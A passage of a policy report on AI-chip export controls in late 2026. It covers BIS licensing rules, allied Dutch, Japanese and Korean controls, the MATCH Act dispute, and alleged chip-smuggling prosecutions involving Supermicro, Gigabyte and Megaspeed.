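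The five-country licence requirement exempts companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Japanese or Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. One argument for the distinction is that the US government can more easily investigate and punish an American parent. The exemption also gives American firms a commercial advantage over companies from allied countries. It may not be permanent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the president has recently talked of restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it was unclear in late November what policy would follow.

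The United Arab Emirates has its own terms. Chips sent there had needed licences since 2023, but BIS eased the controls in a separate rule in July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the November rule requires a licence for the Emirates only where the July rule would, and officials presume approval. Holland & Knight adds that a transaction needs no licence if the US government has approved every entity involved in advance. Other countries on the list now have a reason to seek similar terms, which would mean separate deals with Washington in place of common rules.

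BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Until now, when a government did little about smuggling, the risk fell mostly on its traders. The warning extends that risk to the whole country, though the rule does not define "tolerate evasion".

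### Chips that foreign factories make to order

A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, to produce it. The foreign direct product rule still applies because the foundry uses American tools. However, the foundry may not know what the chip is for or who is behind the company that ordered it.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed the burden of proof. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures* required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process was a data-centre chip in the strictest category, and so needed a licence, unless they could show otherwise. They could show that the design came from an "approved" designer, which BIS had vetted and listed, or an "authorized" one, which qualified through its home country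 and other criteria. Alternatively, an approved packager could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has about 80 billion), even if the designer was unknown.

The November 2026 rule removes some of those options for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. A foundry or packager working for such a designer can rely less on the chip's properties and needs more assurance about the designer. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) interprets the change to mean that only approved and authorized designers can avoid the presumption. Morrison Foerster describes the change more cautiously, as depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

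Under either reading, the rule hurts start-ups outside Taiwan and two groups of partner countries, because only designers from those places can be authorized. Holland & Knight notes that this excludes Israeli designers, which will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Israel is a close US ally with a large chip-design industry. Foundries and packagers will have to turn away or delay some legitimate customers because a false identity is hard to detect from a design file.

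### What the United States itself licenses for China

While BIS was tightening the rules for third countries, it relaxed them for some direct sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review, from 15 January 2026, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These include Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less powerful chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but more and faster memory. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 exceed the limits, so applications to export them to China still face a presumption of denial.

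The exporter must also certify that there is enough supply for American customers. A laboratory in the United States must review each shipment, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the country on its way to China. Morgan Lewis notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds. This arrangement probably lets the government earn money from the sales, as it had sought to do with the Nvidia and AMD sales of 2025.

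Nvidia argues for licensed sales on the grounds that a ban funds its Chinese rivals. Officials also learn from licensed sales who has the chips, which they don't learn when chips are smuggled. The argument against licensed sales is that every H200, legal or smuggled, adds to the computing power the controls were meant to limit. Measured in H100-equivalents, 100,000 licensed H200s add as much as 100,000 smuggled H100s.

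American policy now differs by product, which is a problem for allies. US officials apply a presumption of denial when a South Korean company seeks a licence to sell HBM to a Chinese chip designer, but the same company's memory can reach China inside a licensed H200. Nvidia then earns money from the Chinese customer, and the Korean company earns only what Nvidia pays it. Similarly, Washington wants Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to give up sales to China while Nvidia applies for permission to resume its own. An allied government may still support restrictions on memory and tools because these products help China build its own chip industry, while a finished H200 does not. However, that reasoning is harder to explain to a company losing sales.

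The policy has also been hard for allies to follow because it has changed. An allied government that began refusing licences in 2023, as the United States did, would have had to relax that practice in January 2026 or keep refusing sales that American companies could now make.

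## What do the other producer countries restrict, and what do they stand to gain or lose?

When the United States asks another government to stop a sale to China, that government has to act under its own laws, and the seller is usually a company with large Chinese customers. The Netherlands and Japan now require licenses to export advanced chipmaking tools. South Korea and Taiwan, which make most of the memory and the processors, rely more on American rules that apply to their factories.

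### What each country controls

The Dutch controls are the most important of these because ASML is Dutch. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the first restriction to 2019, when the Dutch government stopped granting licences to send extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. ASML could still sell deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older kind that uses light of a longer wavelength. The best DUV machines use immersion lithography, which focuses the light through water. A chipmaker willing to print the same layer of a chip several times can use them to make fairly advanced chips.

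The Netherlands introduced a national export licence requirement covering some DUV machines on 1 September 2023 (Dutch government, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). It added more DUV models on 7 September 2024 (Dutch government, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024) and some measuring and inspection equipment on 1 April 2025 (Dutch government, *Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened*, 2025).

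The Dutch licence requirement of 2023 for advanced chipmaking equipment is based on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, the public-security clause. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) quotes the official explanation that chips made with this equipment can make "a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications". The requirement applies only to exports that leave the EU, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023). A machine sent to Germany therefore needs no Dutch licence, and German and EU rules govern any onward sale.

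Japan has required export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking tool since July 2023, under a 1949 foreign trade law. Its main toolmakers are Tokyo Electron and the lithography companies Nikon and Canon. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey of the rules as of early 2025, cites a Reuters report that Japanese officials would not presume denial when reviewing applications.

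South Korea's main product at stake is HBM, which the United States restricts. The December 2024 US rules cover Korean HBM and chipmaking tools even when they ship from South Korea. The CSIS survey mentions a possible exemption if Seoul adopts equivalent controls. South Korea has its own law against leaking industrial technology, and has repeatedly used it to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, even where it saw no military use.

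Taiwan announced early on that it would support enforcement of the US foreign direct product rule, which covers most of what its factories make. It also restricts Taiwanese citizens and companies from helping the Chinese chip industry, through regulations separate from its export controls. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its list of companies that Taiwanese firms need a licence to supply. Making chips for either company is therefore subject to both Taiwanese and American controls.

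Germany makes no lithography machines, but ASML relies on the German companies Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for the lasers in its EUV machines. Germany can control unlisted goods under the same Article 9 as the Dutch, and the EU's common list now includes some chipmaking tools and powerful chips. Neither the EU nor its member states have an equivalent of the American Entity List, so they have to use sanctions law, a much heavier measure, to single out a Chinese company.

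### Where allied controls are looser

Most allied countries control chips and tools by listing the items that need a licence. The United States also controls end uses, end users and what its citizens may do, which matters when a tool can be used for both old and new chips. In 2022 SMIC had some plants making 14-nanometre chips and others making less advanced chips, at 28 nanometres or more. An American company could sell ordinary tools to the older plants without a licence, but it needed one to send the same tools to the 14-nanometre plants, and its application would face a presumption of denial. A Japanese competitor needed a licence only if the tool was on Japan's list.

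American engineers need a licence to support advanced chip production in China. Allied governments restrict such services only where they relate to weapons of mass destruction, which they don't interpret to include making advanced chips. The Dutch decree covers technology needed to use the listed machines, so it probably restricts some of ASML's servicing, but it doesn't stop a Dutch engineer from working on an unlisted machine in an advanced Chinese plant.

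Allies also have no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so a company can avoid their controls by moving production abroad. In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers used. Japanese companies then began making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal and largely defeated the purpose of the controls, according to a World Bank analysis cited in the CSIS survey.

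A CSIS survey finds that all the allies it studied can list chips and tools on their own authority, and the Netherlands and Japan both adopted controls in 2023. This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a spring 2026 essay, which claims that the two countries cannot control items the Wassenaar Arrangement has not listed. The allies lack a quick way to target one company or one use. Creating one would take new legislation, which their governments have not been eager to propose.

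### The 2023 understanding and the exemptions

The United States imposed its October 2022 controls before it had its allies' agreement. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese companies were already buying tools as fast as they could and because Washington wanted to show that it would bear costs before asking others to. The risk was that American toolmakers would lose the Chinese market to foreign ones. In many categories, such as etching and deposition, American companies were so strong that Dutch and Japanese companies had little reason to compete. With American sellers out of China, it might have been worth spending billions to develop rival tools, which could then have competed with American ones in other markets.

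In late January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached a deal that some officials preferred to call an "understanding". They published no text, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that the deal covered advanced lithography and included a commitment not to supply substitutes for the American tools that China could no longer buy.

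The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese rules took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase may have been ordinary growth, but the timing suggests that buyers used the delay to stock up.

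The United States then offered allies exemptions from some of its extraterritorial rules. American law had come to cover some ASML machines that Dutch law did not, so the company had to ask Washington for licences to sell them. After the Netherlands widened its controls in September 2024, ASML could apply to the Dutch authorities instead, as The Jordan Times' *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines* reports. The United States introduced its licence exception for countries with equivalent controls that same month. In December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to many more tools, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea.

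These exemptions gave allied governments a reason to match the American rules even if they doubted the rules were wise, because doing so returned licensing decisions to them. The Dutch minister gave security as her only reason for the 2024 change. Either motive would have led to the same decision, so the episode doesn't show whether American pressure produced it.

### What restraint costs

ASML's dependence on China has risen and fallen with the controls. China accounted for about 15% of its equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (Hindustan Times, December 2026). Published figures for 2025 range from 27% to 33%, probably because some count only machines and others include servicing. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026) reports that the company expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales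 of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, or about €9 billion. Tokyo Electron and the American company Applied Materials depend on China even more.

These sums overstate the companies' permanent losses. Demand for chipmaking tools is so high that ASML struggles to meet it, so other customers might buy some of the tools that no longer went to China. China also wants to replace foreign suppliers whether or not their governments restrict exports. In December 2025 it began requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic makers. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of Chinese tool purchases rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Lithography is the exception, and ASML still has much to lose there because CSIS estimates that domestic production meets only about 1% of China's needs.

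South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory plants in China and need foreign tools to keep them running. After October 2022 the United States gave both companies one-year authorisations to keep buying American tools. CSIS reports that they have more recently received one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines. Because these permissions last only a year, they give Washington regular leverage over both companies.

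China also has leverage. In March 2022, when the Dutch were considering further restrictions, its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China "won't just swallow this". China has since restricted exports of several critical minerals, so a European government that tightens controls on ASML has to consider the effect on carmakers and other manufacturers unconnected to AI.

### Nexperia

*The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) traces the dispute over Nexperia, which began with a change in American export law. Nexperia is a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes cheap, simple chips for airbags, lighting and power systems, and more than 70% of them pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging.

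In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List, alleging that it had helped the Chinese government acquire sensitive chip technology. The restrictions did not initially cover Nexperia, a separate company owned by Wingtech. In September 2025 the US Affiliates Rule extended them to any company at least 50% owned by a listed one, including Nexperia.

At the end of that month the Dutch government used Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia. Its Chinese chief executive lost his post in early October, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights. The Dutch government denied acting because of American pressure, but court documents show Dutch officials telling the company that it might win an exemption if it removed the chief executive.

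China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips and told the company's staff in China to ignore orders from the Dutch headquarters. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen had warned that they might have to close factories, and Honda had halted production at plants in Mexico. The carmakers could not easily switch suppliers, because chips for safety systems have to pass lengthy certification.

Presidents Trump and Xi ended the worst of the dispute within days, as part of a wider trade truce that delayed the Affiliates Rule for a year. China resumed some exports in November. The Netherlands later gave up its control of the company as a gesture of goodwill. Carmakers were still working around the shortage in January 2026.

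The United States made the Affiliates Rule and could trade it away, while European companies bore most of the disruption. But the rule alone may not have caused the crisis. China acted after the Dutch takeover, which went further than the rule required, and it is unclear whether China would have blocked the chips without the takeover. Either way, China retaliated by blocking parts that cost very little, and restricting advanced chips did not protect Europe from this.

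Tan proposes that allies answer such retaliation together, for example by restricting machine tools or aircraft parts if China cuts off one member. That would make it less risky to be the first country to restrict a sale. It would also require countries that had gained nothing from the original decision to risk their own trade. Tan acknowledges that the threat only works if no member defects.

### Two suppliers and one buyer

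A simple example shows why a country's losses from acting alone matter so much. Suppose countries A and B can each sell the same tool to a buyer they both regard as a threat, or stop selling it. The scores below combine income and security, with A's score first.

| | B sells | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells** | 10, 10 | 20, 2 |
| **A stops** | 2, 20 | 14, 14 |

If both sell, they share the market and each gets 10. If both stop, they lose the income, but each gets 14 in security. If A stops alone, it gets 2, because it loses its sales and the buyer still gets the tools. B then has the whole market and gets 20.

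Each country does better by selling, whatever the other does. If B stops, A gets 20 by selling and 14 by stopping. If B sells, A gets 10 by selling and 2 by stopping. B's payoffs are the same, so both sell and get 10 each, although each would get 14 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that any country that sells pays a penalty of 7. Selling alone then yields 13, which is less than the 14 from joint restraint, so neither country has a reason to break an agreement once both have stopped. But joint selling is also stable, because each country gets 3 and would get only 2 if it stopped alone. The penalty therefore makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one.

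The outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. With a penalty of 7, stopping is better for A only if it thinks B is more likely than not to stop. If the penalty is above 8, selling into a shared market yields less than 2, so stopping is better whatever B does, and joint selling is no longer stable. If the penalty is below 6, it doesn't change the outcome, because selling alone still yields more than 14.

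A reward for stopping exports influences a country's choice as much as a penalty of the same size. The reward is a greater burden, however, because someone has to provide it for as long as both countries comply, whereas a penalty that works never has to be imposed. Exemption from American licensing is a light burden because the United States gives up only paperwork and some control.

The model leaves out the buyer's response. Suppose China retaliates against any country that stops selling, reducing that country's payoff by 5. Joint restraint is then worth 9 instead of 14. A penalty has to exceed 11 instead of 6 to make an agreement stable, and 13 instead of 8 to rule out joint selling. If China punishes only a country that stops alone, the first threshold goes back to 6 but the second stays at 13, so both outcomes are possible over a wider range of penalties, from 6 to 13.

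The example also gives both countries the same scores, but the United States values slowing China's chip industry more than the Netherlands does, and the Netherlands earns more of its income from the tools in question. The example leaves out repeated dealings, which can sustain cooperation without a penalty because a country that breaks an agreement today can expect the other to do the same tomorrow. It also leaves out hidden sales. A penalty deters little if nobody notices the offence, and in the Toshiba case Japan's licensing office unknowingly approved a forbidden sale.

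The 14 is the most disputed number, and much of the argument between The Hague and Washington is about its size. It depends on joint restraint keeping China from getting the tools. If China would soon build its own, the security gain might be worth less than 10. In that case there would be no dilemma, because both countries would do better to go on selling.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act is the clearest attempt to impose a penalty. The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would give American agencies 90 days from enactment to identify the tools that China cannot make in volume at a comparable standard, and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips. The agencies would immediately ask allied governments to refuse licences for those tools throughout China, refuse almost all equipment for the listed plants, and require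 licences for servicing there.

Allies would have 240 days to comply, with one possible extension of up to 60 days. Their laws could differ from the American ones if they had the "same practical effect". If a country fell short, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's tools, and could do so on the basis of any American content. The controls would exempt existing plants in China that remain foreign-owned, which would protect Samsung and SK Hynix. The act would expire after five years.

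The U.S. Senate's version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), was stricter in some respects. It gave allies 150 days, extendable by 90, and directed officials to refuse licences for servicing. It named five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, as warranting comprehensive controls. It also called a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" the best and most sustainable route.

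*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action, presents the bill as closing the gap between American and allied rules. Supporters can point to the DUV machines that Chinese factories have bought, at least 340 by one estimate, more than double the number at the end of 2023. SMIC uses such machines to make Huawei's AI processors.

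Opponents reply that the same machines make ordinary chips. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and the Hindustan Times article argues that blocking most DUV sales would tighten chip supply far beyond AI. The article also says that only about 40% of each wafer from SMIC's advanced process yields usable chips, compared with the usual 80%, and that SMIC may not be able to make its circuits any smaller. ASML's managers say that wider controls would speed up the development of Chinese rivals. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the growth of Chinese toolmakers gives the argument some support.

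Servicing may matter more than new sales, because Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for about three years of expansion. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months. It also reports that ASML's finance chief estimates a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. On 2026 sales, that would be roughly €6.5 billion.

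The Dutch government's main objection to the MATCH Act is about sovereignty. The House text would allow American officials to reimpose controls if an ally's licensing practice became materially weaker, so they would in effect be reviewing Dutch licence decisions for as long as the act lasted. CoCom members could also block one another's exports, but the act gives the Netherlands no say over American licences. The Dutch government prefers to decide case by case. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

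The Dutch also point out that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. That complaint had weakened somewhat by December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling those chips there, and that a companion bill would block sales of its more advanced Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

As of early December 2026 the act had not passed, but it was closer than ever. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the servicing provision to let companies maintain restricted tools with American permission. How much that helps ASML depends on how often officials grant permission. If the act became law at the end of December, the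 House deadline of 240 days would fall in late August 2027.

Dutch opposition had meanwhile hardened. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on preventing the act from passing. Parliament wrote to Congress in protest, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), and the European Commission also wants the bill dropped. Sjoerdsma said that if the act passed, he would ask the US administration not to enforce it, and that the Netherlands and the EU would consider whether countermeasures were necessary.

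The threat may therefore stop the sales without producing an agreement. If American law will block ASML's exports anyway, the Dutch government could adopt its own controls and take back the licensing decisions, as it did in 2024. Or it could leave the blocking to Washington and tell Beijing that the choice was not Dutch. Leaving it to Washington might reduce Chinese retaliation, though the Nexperia case suggests it would not prevent it. American officials would also have to enforce the rules on ASML without the willing help of the Dutch authorities, who are much better placed to know what the company ships.

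Negotiating an alternative in eight months would also require experienced American staff. CSIS reports that BIS has lost many of the experts who handled earlier deals and has cut back its contacts with foreign governments. If BIS does not replace those experts, the deadline could pass without the talks that are supposed to come first.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched the Pax Silica partnership in December 2025. By late June 2026, its members included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) cites an American official as saying that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would join that week. Members sign a non-binding declaration, and the United States has set up a $250 million fund for infrastructure and critical minerals.

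The declaration does not oblige members to control any item or refuse any licence, though they can choose to coordinate export controls through the partnership. The lack of obligation probably explains why the partnership has grown so quickly. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands in Washington on 23 June, during a trip on which he also lobbied against the MATCH Act. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and a Chinese-led AI body, according to a summary published with RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*.

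A long membership list is therefore poor evidence that members will give up sales. The fund is a small reward next to ASML's €9 billion a year from China, and most of its benefits go to mining and infrastructure rather than to toolmakers. Regular meetings could still help. Between the two thresholds in the example above, each country stops only if it expects the other to stop too, and governments can form that expectation more easily if they share their plans. Members would have to tell one another which licences they intend to grant, which the declaration does not oblige them to do.

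## How do restricted chips get to China?

Licensing officials can refuse a Chinese buyer only if the application names one. In most public cases, the paperwork named a company in Southeast Asia, and American law at the time often required no licence for that first sale. Companies along the sales channel therefore did most of the checking.

### The sales channel

Nvidia's chips go to server makers, such as Supermicro in the United States and Gigabyte in Taiwan. The server makers sell directly to large customers and reach smaller ones through distributors and resellers. Distributors buy in bulk, while resellers find customers, put together orders and arrange delivery, usually by hiring a freight forwarder.

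Each company in the supply chain knows its own customer but mostly relies on what that customer says about the next buyer. A server maker can ask who will use the machines, but the answer comes from a reseller, who earns nothing if it stops the sale. The freight forwarder knows only the delivery address and a description of the crates. Once the servers arrive, the customer can resell them to a company that has never dealt with the manufacturer or made any commitments to it.

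Legal responsibility weakens at the same points. A reseller in California who invents an end user can go to prison, but American police cannot arrest a re-exporter in Malaysia. Before 19 November 2026, a manufacturer had usually met its legal obligations if it had collected a signed promise from a Malaysian buyer and seen nothing suspicious. American law also forbids companies to keep servicing goods they know have been diverted, which gives a manufacturer a reason to act when it learns of a diversion, but arguably also a reason not to look for one.

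C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, argues in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* that the rules already require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but that enforcement is weak. It wants stricter verification of intermediaries.

### Managers who allegedly overrode the checks

The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, a manufacturer whose compliance staff became suspicious. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified as Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro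 often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its Taiwanese facilities to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a total that news reports sometimes give as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth went to China, within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The true amount could be much closer to $2.5 billion, since prosecutors describe the diversion as systematic.

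As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The defendants allegedly also staged dummy servers for inspectors and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

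The compliance team had apparently asked, rightly, whether this customer could plausibly use so many machines. If the allegations are true, the check failed because people senior enough to influence the answer were part of the scheme. Compliance departments also work for companies that make money from the sales they approve, so the large, growing customers that are the most suspicious are also the hardest to turn away.

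Supermicro is not a defendant. It says the three men deceived it, and it has cut ties with them and hired outside lawyers and investigators to review its trade compliance. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. No court has tested the allegations yet.

In a second case, announced within two weeks of the first, prosecutors accused three men of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips from a California hardware company. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* says they planned to ship the chips to China through Thailand. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says that the men failed its checks and never received its chips. Nvidia has an interest in that account, but failed attempts seldom become public, so the known cases probably make sellers' checks look worse than they are.

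### Resellers and signed forms

The FBI arrested Greg Lui on 1 October 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a small company in City of Industry, California, that *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) calls a solution provider, which usually means a reseller that also designs systems.

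Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui told American manufacturers that the servers were for permitted customers outside China, then had freight forwarders send them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to those two countries required no American licence at the time. In January 2024, Lui emailed an associate that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers. The email included an export-compliance form in which the company acknowledged that it could not send the servers on to restricted destinations, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). Lui ordered 27 of them for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, and sent them to Kuala Lumpur.

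Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* describes a later email to a Malaysian official alleging that the servers went next to a buyer in China. It is unclear what the official did with the information. Prosecutors also say that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies are normally paid to move servers and don't buy them, so the payments were a warning sign. Earthmade and its banks could see the payments, but the manufacturers, who were responsible for judging the end user, saw only forms.

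The Los Angeles case of August 2025 is smaller and followed a similar route. Prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living near the city with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The exports allegedly ran from October 2022, when the controls began, to July 2025. The Justice Department said at the time that the forwarders had not paid for the goods they received, and that the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China. If so, comparing the name on the payment with the name on the shipment would have given reason for suspicion, but nobody in the channel was required to do this.

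*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026), a proposal for locating chips by radio, notes that investigators reconstructed both cases from shipping and payment records months or years later. Prosecutors can use such records to convict a smuggler, but by then the servers have been running in China for some time.

The two defendants in the Los Angeles case and Lui are presumed innocent. In a comparable case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four more people over Nvidia chips that allegedly went through Malaysia and Thailand (Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for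 Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

### A rack in Shanghai

Sellers in those cases received false information before the goods shipped. In the Gigabyte case, the seller may have received true information but lost track of the hardware afterwards.

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte GB300 NVL72 was in a Shanghai data centre. The system is a single cabinet that weighs well over a tonne and holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier argued that such racks were too big and heavy to smuggle easily.

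Bloomberg found a Gigabyte server rack with 72 Nvidia chips in China because a Shanghai company had pledged it as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the financing documents listed its serial numbers (Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026)). Three days later, Gigabyte announced that it had matched the serial numbers to a sample unit shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

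Gigabyte says it had the necessary export permits and a contract that forbade resale. It does not know how the rack reached Shanghai, has asked the customer to explain, and has promised to stop supplying the customer if it broke the agreement. But Gigabyte had made further small shipments to the same customer since late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The company apparently had no routine way to learn that the first rack had moved. The serial numbers made it possible to trace the rack's origin within days, but only after someone in China had published them.

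The missing safeguard was therefore a check after delivery. A written promise not to resell lets the seller sue or cut off a buyer who breaks it, but doesn't help the seller detect a resale. Gigabyte now plans deeper checks on buyers' origins and shareholders. Those might have exposed a front company, but they would do little about a buyer that looked honest and later sold the rack.

The customer's name is not public, and Gigabyte says only that the customer is not one of seven Southeast Asian companies that the US government blacklisted the week before. The Malaysian company may have sold, lent or lost the rack to someone else. The Shanghai data centre has links to Alice Huang, the former chief executive of the Singaporean company Megaspeed, but Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack.

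Malaysia's trade minister responded by urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer records, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. The request suggests the Malaysian government knew less than Nvidia about who was importing these chips. Nvidia has also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the new licensing rule.

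Restricted chips are sometimes sold openly once they are in China. C4ADS read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million. Regional resellers without an Nvidia licence often handled the sales, and the chips were frequently a few lines in a large order of other equipment. The total is tiny, fewer chips than the Shanghai rack held, but it shows that public institutions can buy restricted chips through ordinary tenders. This suggests that sellers in China do not expect trouble from the Chinese authorities.

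### The Megaspeed allegations

The largest allegation concerns Megaspeed, which rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and was an official Nvidia partner. It began in 2023 as the Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games company, and became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in the region.

The news site The Information alleges that a network of companies, including Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China. The chips were mostly H100s and H200s and were worth at least $7.5 billion, or about $31,000 each, a plausible price for those models. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, the total includes about $4.6 billion of chips imported through Megaspeed from 2023 to 2025 and $2 billion of chips routed through Speedmatrix.

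Outlook India notes that Reuters could not independently verify the allegations. The Information describes both moving hardware into China and renting Chinese customers access to hardware that stays in Southeast Asia. A chip that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and rented out there may have served a Chinese company without being smuggled. The $7.5 billion figure is a sound measure of diversion only if it counts just the hardware moved into China.

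A year earlier the *New York Times* had put Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion and reported that the company might have passed chips or computing power to Chinese firms. Nvidia then denied that Megaspeed had ties to China (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia*).

Documents that Reuters described on 1 December 2026 support the claims about scale more than those about smuggling. They cover 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, together worth $13.3 billion. One records a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems (about $3.5 million each), linked to a computing agreement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The documents do not show who ultimately used the computing power or that any hardware reached China, according to Dnews' Greek-language article *Αποκάλυψη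 Reuters*.

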